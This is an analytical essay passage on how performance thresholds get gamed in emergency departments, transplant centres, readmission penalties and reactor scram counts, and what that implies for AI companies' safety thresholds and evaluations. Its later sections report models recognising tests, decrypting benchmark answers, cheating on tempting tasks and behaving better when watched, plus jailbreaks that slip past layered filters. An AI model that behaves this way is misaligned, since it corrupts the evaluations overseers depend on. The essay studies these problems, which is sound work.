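Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real, because nobody had audited the data systematically. A comparison within the UK suggests that much of it was. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. None of those three had such ratings. These are also reported figures, but it would take a great deal of false reporting to produce so large a difference.

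*Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) looked for side effects of the four-hour target in data from all 155 English hospital trusts (the organisations that run the hospitals) between 2003 and 2006. It found much shorter waits and no evidence that hospitals had neglected other work or manipulated the figures. These results conflict less with Bevan and Hood's examples than they seem to, because tricks that a few hospitals use on a few patients may not show up in national data, and the examples cannot show how common the tricks were. OHE, a health economics research organisation, reports that shorter average waits went with higher readmission rates across 161 trusts, but this is only a correlation, and busy hospitals might have both for other reasons.

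In the most informative study, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) found a very large spike in patients leaving at four hours, and used it to estimate the target's effects. They assumed that the target did not affect stays of less than three hours or more than 400 minutes, and fitted a smooth curve to those stays to estimate how many patients would have left at each time in between without the target. They then compared the treatment and deaths expected without the target with those that actually occurred.

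Patients in the affected range left 21 minutes sooner on average, and those whose waits the target cut from over four hours to under four left 59 minutes sooner. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted a larger share of patients to the wards, an increase of 4.6 percentage points, or 12%. Many of these extra admissions seem to have been made to meet the target, because they led to no significant increase in procedures or time on the wards. Total costs rose by about 5%, but deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%.

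Gruber and colleagues then asked whether patients had benefited from the shorter waits or from the extra admissions. Deaths fell the most among patients with more dangerous conditions, for whom the target cut waits by more but did not add more admissions. The target's effect on admissions was different when the wards were crowded, but its effect on waits was much the same and its effect on deaths did not vary. Both results suggest that faster treatment, rather than extra admissions, reduced deaths.

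The estimate would be wrong if staff had hurried healthier patients through and left sicker ones to miss the target. Gruber and colleagues found that the patients hurried through were similar in age and predicted risk of death to those left behind, and had slightly worse medical histories. Staff also had little chance to choose, since only three or four patients in a typical department were approaching the limit at any time. The finding is strong evidence that a target can distort medical decisions and still save lives. Black (2022) used related evidence in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* to argue against a plan to abolish the target. Black wrote that waits much longer than four hours noticeably increase deaths among patients who need admission.

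### When the real improvements run out

New Zealand set a similar target in 2009 of six hours for 95% of patients. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) studied four hospitals using six years of records and 68 interviews with managers and clinicians.

The researchers tested for false entries by counting stays recorded as exactly 360 minutes. If staff record times accurately, these should make up about a tenth of all stays between 360 and 369 minutes. At one hospital the share reached 24%. The researchers also measured the spike at the six-hour limit by comparing the number of stays that ended in the 15 minutes up to the limit with the numbers in the 15 minutes on either side. None of the four hospitals had much of a spike in 2009, but all of them had one by 2012.

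Another hospital sent patients referred by family doctors straight to a short-stay unit but still counted them as emergency patients with a stay of a few minutes. They made up 24% of its emergency patients in 2012. The hospital reported that 97.8% of patients met the target late that year, and without this group the figure would still have been about 97%. The practice therefore explains little of the hospital's rise from 55.5% in 2009. Moving other patients to short-stay units just before the six-hour limit may have contributed more to the rise.

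Gaming increased after the hospitals had made their real improvements, and as they opened or expanded short-stay units. Where gaming was most common, Tenbensel and colleagues attributed it more to senior managers' strategies than to the motives of front-line staff. A study that covers only a threshold's first two years may therefore find mostly real progress, even if gaming accounts for most of the apparent progress in the next two.

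### What flagged transplant centres did

Medicare's outcome test for transplant centres counted patients who died after a transplant, but not those who died waiting for one. A centre near the limit could therefore improve its results by refusing frail patients or less promising organs.

*Association of Center Performance Evaluations and Kidney Transplant Volume* (Schold, Buccini and colleagues, 2013) followed 203 US kidney centres through six reports between 2007 and 2009. In at least one report, 46 centres had significantly worse results than expected. These centres later performed 22.4 fewer transplants on average, while the others performed 7.8 more. The flagged centres also used fewer kidneys that had spent a long time in cold storage, and the other centres were more likely to increase their share of kidneys from higher-risk donors.

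This looks like the caution that critics of the rule had feared, but the flagged centres also treated fewer privately insured patients, which could mean instead that insurers or patients had gone elsewhere. The 46 flagged centres lost about 1,030 transplants and the other 157 gained about 1,220, so the total did not fall. The averages don't show whether the patients who lost their place at one centre gained one at another.

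If patients did move away from flagged centres, some of them probably benefited. *Prognostic Value of SRTR Kidney Transplant Report Cards in the United States* (Heaphy, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2013) found that patients at centres flagged in the previous period had a 40% higher risk of dying within a year of transplant. The flag was therefore a useful warning, even though it was based on small, noisy numbers.

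Refusing risky kidneys may not have protected the centres. The expected number of failures already accounts for organ quality, and researchers at the national registry later found no evidence that centres accepting higher-risk kidneys were more likely to be flagged. But a surgeon who doesn't trust the adjustment will still refuse the kidney. Stith and Hirth (2016), in *The Effect of Performance Standards on Health Care Provider Behavior*, point out that even enforced standards may not improve quality if gaming the system costs a centre less than improving its care.

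### Did readmission penalties cost lives?

Since October 2012 Medicare has also cut its payments to hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days of going home. At first the penalties covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Hospitals can reduce readmissions by preparing patients better for life at home, or by keeping returning patients in the emergency department or "under observation", neither of which counts as an admission. Some doctors feared that patients would die because they were not admitted when they needed to be.

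In a 2018 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Rishi Wadhera and colleagues examined 8.3 million hospital stays from 2005 to 2015. Deaths in the 30 days after discharge had already been rising among heart failure patients, and they rose faster once the penalties began. The difference was about 25 extra deaths per 10,000 patients. Deaths from pneumonia also rose, but deaths after heart attacks did not. Most of the increase was among patients who had not been readmitted, as the doctors had feared.

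Rohan Khera and colleagues, in JAMA Network Open the same year, studied the same three conditions and found no change in the trend when the government announced or introduced the penalties.

Part of the disagreement comes from whether studies count deaths from admission or from discharge. If hospitals send dying patients home or to a hospice sooner, more deaths happen after discharge even if the total number doesn't change. When Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission, they found no significant increase for any of the three conditions. That makes it doubtful that the penalties raised deaths overall, though it doesn't rule out harm to some patients whom hospitals should have readmitted.

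### Counting reactor shutdowns

The scram rate at a US nuclear plant includes shutdowns that operators trigger manually. An operator who sees a pump failing can scram the reactor immediately, which raises the rate, or try to fix the problem, which may avoid a scram. People in the industry worried that counting manual scrams would discourage operators from shutting down immediately, which is the safer choice. But if manual scrams were left out, operators could keep equipment failures out of the figures by scramming just before the automatic system did.

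The NRC kept counting both manual and automatic scrams, and limited the incentive to delay in other ways. A plant can have about three unplanned scrams in a year and remain Green, so one cautious decision seldom has consequences. The definition covers rapid shutdowns by any means, so operators can't avoid the count by using a different method. Since 2007, another indicator has counted *scrams with complications*, for example when control rods fail to drop or the plant loses its normal supply of cooling water. More than one of these in a year makes a plant White. An operator who waits while equipment fails is more likely to end up with one, which is a reason not to wait. If an operator still hesitates, the automatic system limits the damage.

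A related indicator counts unplanned power changes of more than 20%, but not those that begin at least 72 hours after staff discover the problem. These later changes are exempt because staff have had time to plan the work properly. However, the exemption also gives a manager who could be ready at hour 60 a reason to wait until hour 72.

### The cost of declaring an AI threshold crossed

Anthropic justified the 2026 rewrite of its policy partly by arguing that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold. GovAI explains that reaching one would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Avoiding the declaration could mislead the public about the risk. The employee who led the rewrite has described enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards would be strong enough in time, but does not think the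 company made any unreasonable decisions.

The hospital evidence makes this argument believable, but it also suggests that outsiders would have trouble detecting the problem at an AI company. False entries leave a visible spike in an emergency department's data because it has thousands of patients, whereas a company makes too few threshold decisions a year to show such a pattern. Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 in August 2026 was just below its threshold of 2, but a single estimate near a limit does not prove manipulation.

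If severe consequences were the main obstacle to honesty, weaker ones should have led to more honest reports. The record since February is mixed. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, when doing so had few immediate consequences. But it did so in a prospectus, and US law makes companies liable for misleading investors, so the milder policy may not have been the reason. The August report was written under the same policy, yet its public version still expressed more certainty than the private one. Anthropic had other reasons to play down the acceleration, including commercial secrecy, and its two remaining duties to delay also depended on the threshold.

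Companies sometimes act even when a threshold requires expensive measures. Anthropic and OpenAI could add costly protections against biological weapons in 2025, without waiting for proof of danger, because the protections were achievable and largely ready. The employee who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy believes the old version made its models harder to jailbreak than they would otherwise have been. The next level seemed to require protection against theft by foreign governments, and the company saw no way to achieve that within a couple of years without something close to a pause. Companies have a reason to prepare for requirements they can meet, but when they can't meet them, the easiest way to comply is to find that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

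A severe consequence can also bias a company's judgment of its safeguards. OpenAI must halt development at its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so it has a reason to judge them adequate. Anthropic's old escape clause had a similar weakness. GovAI notes that a company using such a clause would want to argue that it added little to the existing risk, even if that was untrue.

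Weaker consequences also have a drawback. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act, whereas a report that describes the risk as unacceptable but defends the release would attract much less attention.

Both options leave the company to judge itself. A nuclear plant also has good reason to deny that its performance has declined, so the NRC decides the plant's column itself. Anthropic's argument therefore supports using an outside judge at least as well as it supports a weaker penalty. In February 2026, no outside body had both the access and the authority to do the job, so Anthropic's choice was easier to defend than it would be if one existed. A mild duty with a candid report is better than a strict duty that a company avoids by never declaring that it has crossed a threshold, but a strict duty with an independent judge would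 be better than either.

### Making thresholds harder to game

The surest way to stop people from neglecting what a threshold leaves out is to measure that too. US transplant centres are now also judged on how many patients die before a transplant and how often they accept the organs they are offered, according to *Variability in clinical triggers for organ donation referrals*, so turning away frail patients or usable kidneys affects a centre's results. Schold has also suggested rewarding centres for performing more transplants. But extra measures do little if only a few have consequences. England's hospital ratings drew on about 50 kinds of target, but a handful mattered most, and a study of intensive care found no relationship between a hospital's rating and the quality of its care.

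Graded consequences reduce the reward for a tiny change at the limit. If the hospital in the first example paid €6 for every minute past 240, a false entry that removed five minutes would save €30 instead of €200. The hospital would also have a reason to hurry the patient on course for 330 minutes, since each minute cut would cost €5 and avoid €6 in fines. Medicare's readmission penalty works roughly this way, growing with the number of excess readmissions up to a maximum. Larger rewards or penalties are not necessarily more effective. In a study of performance pay for doctors, Bond found that bonus size made little difference, while slightly higher thresholds improved performance at no extra cost.

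An AI company could have intermediate steps between publishing a report and halting development. GovAI suggests requiring the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability, or committing to minimum staffing or spending on safety. A company would find it easier to admit that it had reached a threshold if the first consequence were one of these steps.

Graded fines still leave a reason to falsify the records of long stays, so someone has to check them. Suppose an auditor checks one record in 20 at random, and the hospital pays €5,000 for each false one the auditor finds. A false entry then has an expected cost of 5,000 / 20 = €250, which is more than the €200 it saves. If the auditor checks only one in 50, the expected cost falls to €100, which is less than the saving. Tenbensel and colleagues concluded that New Zealand's hospitals could game their target because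 nobody independent verified the times. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 English trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

Bevan and Hood recommend keeping some details of the checks unpredictable. They compare this with speed cameras, where drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on. The rules for choosing what to check can be public even if the choice is random. For AI, an evaluator could publish what it tests for and how it scores the results, but keep the questions secret and test without notice.

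Auditors also need help from people inside the organisation. Bevan and Hood cite research showing that nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia get a useful tip from staff on nearly every visit. Employees say more when they don't expect punishment, which is also why airlines protect pilots' flight data. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its policy, and shares unredacted Risk Reports with employees who have regular clearance. They can check whether the public version sounds more certain than the full report.

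## Can AI use the kind of threshold that reactors and aircraft have?

The thresholds that work best in other industries meet five conditions. A reactor that shuts down automatically at high pressure meets all of them:

- **The quantity is closely tied to harm.** Too much pressure can break the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water.
- **The measurement is repeatable.** Four sensors on the same system give nearly the same reading, whoever looks at them.
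- **Engineers have a record of failures.** They know from long experience how often sensors, valves and pumps break down.
- **There is warning time.** The pressure passes the trigger before it reaches the dangerous level.
- **The remedy is known.** Dropping the control rods stops the chain reaction.

The main thing frontier AI lacks for this kind of threshold is a record of failures. The catastrophes that companies' thresholds are meant to prevent have not happened, so companies have to rely on tests, and there is a statistical limit to what tests can prove.

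### How many safe hours prove one in a billion?

Suppose a model refuses all of 1,000 test requests for help with a weapon. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If the model fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is given by

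(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

For 1,000 tests, that is 0.3%. If people then make 100,000 such requests a month, the tests cannot rule out 300 successes a month.

By the same rule, showing that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 208 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made a similar calculation at NASA for a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one computer could expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten.

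Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, can give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Anyone who claims much better odds needs strong evidence from outside the test.

AI companies can build up a record of use faster than aircraft makers can. A chatbot with 50 million conversations a day reaches three billion in two months, so its developer can soon learn how often it makes ordinary mistakes. But that record starts only after release, includes only the failures that someone notices, and starts again with each new model. It is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because an attacker will search for the rare wording that works.

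### What aviation does instead

Aircraft engineers estimate very small failure probabilities by testing parts and multiplying their individual probabilities of failure. Demonstrating a sensor failure rate of one in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing, which 1,000 sensors can complete in under two weeks. If a second sensor fails just as rarely and for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in 10 billion.

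Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are unrelated. Butler and Finelli accept that assumption for physical parts in separate housings with separate power supplies, but reject it for design errors, which come from human reasoning. Suppose three teams each write a flight-control program that runs once per second and gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the aircraft follows the majority. If the errors were unrelated, the majority would be wrong about once in 100 million hours. If all three programs went wrong on the same inputs, the majority would be wrong about once every 280 hours.

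John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Short tests won't reveal the rarer joint failures. By Butler and Finelli's figures, even a century of testing would probably miss those that happen once in ten million hours, though that rate could be hundreds of times higher than the engineers had calculated.

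Aviation regulators therefore set no numerical limit on software errors. The guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote prescribe good development practice and documentation instead, because no available method gave results "in which confidence can be placed". A later edition, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, repeats this almost word for word. The one-in-a-billion figure also leaves out software faults.

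British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s never allowed designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times the plant needed it. If the plant required a lower failure rate, it had to have some other protection as well.

### What would the equivalent be for a trained model?

An engineer can read flight software and trace each function back to a written requirement. AI developers choose the data and the training method, but training then sets billions of numbers that nobody designed individually. Reviewers have no list of parts with known failure rates.

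Overload tests don't carry over to AI either. Engineers can test a beam with more weight than it will ever carry in use, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually fails on particular combinations of inputs, not at high levels of some identifiable stress. A chatbot may likewise refuse a direct request for weapon instructions and then answer the same request when it is written as part of a short story.

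Companies can add layers of protection, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4. If three layers each missed one attack in 100, for unrelated reasons, only one attack in a million would get through. But a jailbreak that disguises a request as chemistry homework may get past all three, much as a hard input can cause errors in programs written separately by three programmers. Testers would have to measure how often the layers fail together, so adding layers doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed.

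A good history is weaker evidence than it seems. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argues partly from experience with its earlier models that newer ones are unlikely to have hidden harmful goals. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for arguments of this type. A person who starts with no opinion and then sees *n* successes in a row should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

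After ten good models, the formula gives 11/12, or 92%. It also assumes that the next model will resemble the last ten, which is hard to defend when abilities are growing quickly.

The British nuclear approach is better suited to AI. A company can assume that its model will fail fairly often and add a simpler safeguard around it, such as OpenAI's control that stops a training job if the model reaches the internet. That control protects against a model that escapes, but not against one that gives a customer dangerous advice in an ordinary chat.

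### Why the same model can get different scores

By August 2026 Anthropic's best models were too capable for its quick biology tests to be informative, and they were becoming too capable for its most concrete research tests. Harder tests are expensive to build. Kinniment and colleagues report that the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. A professional needs more than three working days to attempt one task of that length.

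AI evaluators still rely on judgment. METR spent ten working days assessing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, combining benchmark scores supplied by Anthropic with a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and a few tests of its own. That is a sensible way to form an opinion, but a second team could reach a different one from the same material. In the November study of Anthropic's pace, METR wrote that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it meant overall.

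Models can also detect that they are being tested. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. The resulting score does not measure how well the model searches.

A model might behave well in a safety test only because it believes it is being tested. Anthropic has looked for this in its automated audits, using tools that read a model's internal states. Its reviewers judged that Claude Mythos 5.2's belief that it was in a test affected a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes these figures and objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the model's behaviour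 changed, or in which direction. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the US level in a few months.

Two experiments from November suggest that the effect is hard to correct. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The researcher spent a couple of days on this one task and calls the work very tentative.

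*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the true purpose of the test shifted the results strongly, and telling it a false purpose shifted them strongly in the opposite direction.

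These findings are compatible, since the line peralice added also gave a clue to the benchmark's purpose. They suggest that a safety test may overstate the danger of one model and understate that of another. Engineers can allow for a pressure sensor that may read 3 bar too low, but they would struggle if the size and direction of the error changed with each new reactor.

Results also depend on how hard the testers try. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so a tester who allows only one attempt may badly underestimate what an attacker who keeps trying could do. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step, but it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

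### The missing buffer

Reactor engineers can calculate a safe trigger from the limit, the sensor error and how fast the pressure can rise. Anthropic's 2023 policy attempted something similar with its sixfold buffer, which was meant to leave room for a model to grow between tests. A year later, the company conceded that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had used observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic considered this a minimal risk while abilities were improving fairly smoothly, but warned that it might need numerical predictions later.

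Less than two years later, the company was less sure that change would be smooth. The August 2026 Risk Report lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

Even smooth growth now leaves little time. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Anthropic's Risk Reports can be six months apart, and in that time a horizon of 10 hours would grow to about 32. Choosing a trigger with enough buffer also requires knowing at how many hours a model becomes dangerous, and nobody knows that.

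### Some dangers come closer than others

Cyberattacks are probably the easiest danger to measure, because a test can check whether a model is able to break into a realistic copy of a well-defended network, which is very close to the harm itself. Tests for biological weapons measure the danger less directly, since an attacker with a good written plan still has to do difficult laboratory work. But companies can guard against weapons misuse with filters and account checks, which are cheap enough to use before a company is sure it needs them.

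Loss of control is much harder to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on tests of its goals simply because it learned in training to do well on them.

A model is easier to make safe than a reactor in one respect, because it doesn't keep producing heat after shutdown. Its owner can leave it switched off for as long as necessary, but loses that option once someone steals or publishes the model's weights. For automated research, companies haven't agreed which protections would be sufficient to let work continue, and the evidence was not enough to determine whether Anthropic's research pace had doubled.

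### Four ways to set a threshold anyway

AI companies could adopt numerical risk thresholds despite the uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues argue that such thresholds discourage wishful reasoning, help a company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers, and keep it from committing to particular safeguards too early. But the risk is hard to estimate. Suppose an analyst breaks a biological attack into five steps and estimates the probability of each to within a factor of three. If the errors are unrelated, the combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 12. If the errors all go in the same direction, the combined estimate could be off by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. A risk estimated at one in 10,000 could then be as high as about one in 41.

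In 1990 the NRC decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to use as licensing requirements, even though it had decades of data on pumps and valves. The data for AI are far worse, so it would be strange to rely more heavily on such estimates there. The estimates are still useful for comparing dangers and for showing the assumptions behind a decision.

Koessler and colleagues prefer capability thresholds informed by risk estimates. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk but left open whether to define them by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or how a model is used. Companies have since adopted capability thresholds much more readily than the risk estimates meant to inform them. Without those estimates, outsiders can't tell why a company chose one level of capability and not a lower one.

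Capability thresholds also have every weakness of the tests they rely on. They worked reasonably well for weapons in 2025 because Anthropic and OpenAI were willing to act when they were unsure whether a model had crossed one. They are much less useful where acting under that uncertainty would mean stopping work for months.

A third option is *a written argument for safety*, which reviewers accept or reject. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a later catastrophe through their own harmful actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". It was published with an internal review and one by METR. The method resembles the way aviation approves software. A written argument can include evidence that no single score captures, and critics can see exactly which step they dispute.

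The August Risk Report's argument about misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims. One is that severe hidden misalignment, present in all situations, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence, each of which makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Like the three flight-control programs, these lines of evidence may share one, because experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones could both mislead if models behave better when they recognise a test.

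Reviewers have also agreed more readily with the conclusions than with the arguments. In May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic about automated research if it had relied only on the company's evidence. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted that the risk from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a reason that weakens as new models become more capable. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

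Cotra worries that plans to audit such arguments are premature, because companies don't yet make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence first, to help researchers develop standards. This is a good reason not to treat a reviewer's approval as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to postpone reviews. Companies will act on their own arguments in the meantime, and METR has already found faults in such arguments by reviewing them.

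The least ambitious option is to use *early, easily measured triggers that only start a closer examination*. Koessler and colleagues recommend using training compute this way, and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds use test scores for the same purpose. Medicine largely works this way too, since a high NEWS2 score prompts a doctor to examine the patient but doesn't determine the treatment. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary examination, so a company can set the trigger low, in the range where test scores still differ between models. Some triggers don't depend on a model's behaviour, such as the months since the last examination or the computing power that AI agents use for research. A model can't lower those figures by recognising a test and behaving differently.

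The objection to a low trigger is that every new model will soon cross it. The trigger would then no longer identify the models that most need attention, and the few qualified evaluators would have to examine every new model. Companies would have to keep adding higher triggers as models improve, which is tedious but possible.

An early trigger also doesn't settle what the company must do when examiners can't rule out danger, which will often happen. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the stronger safeguards in such cases. Without such a rule, the company can carry on as before after an inconclusive examination.
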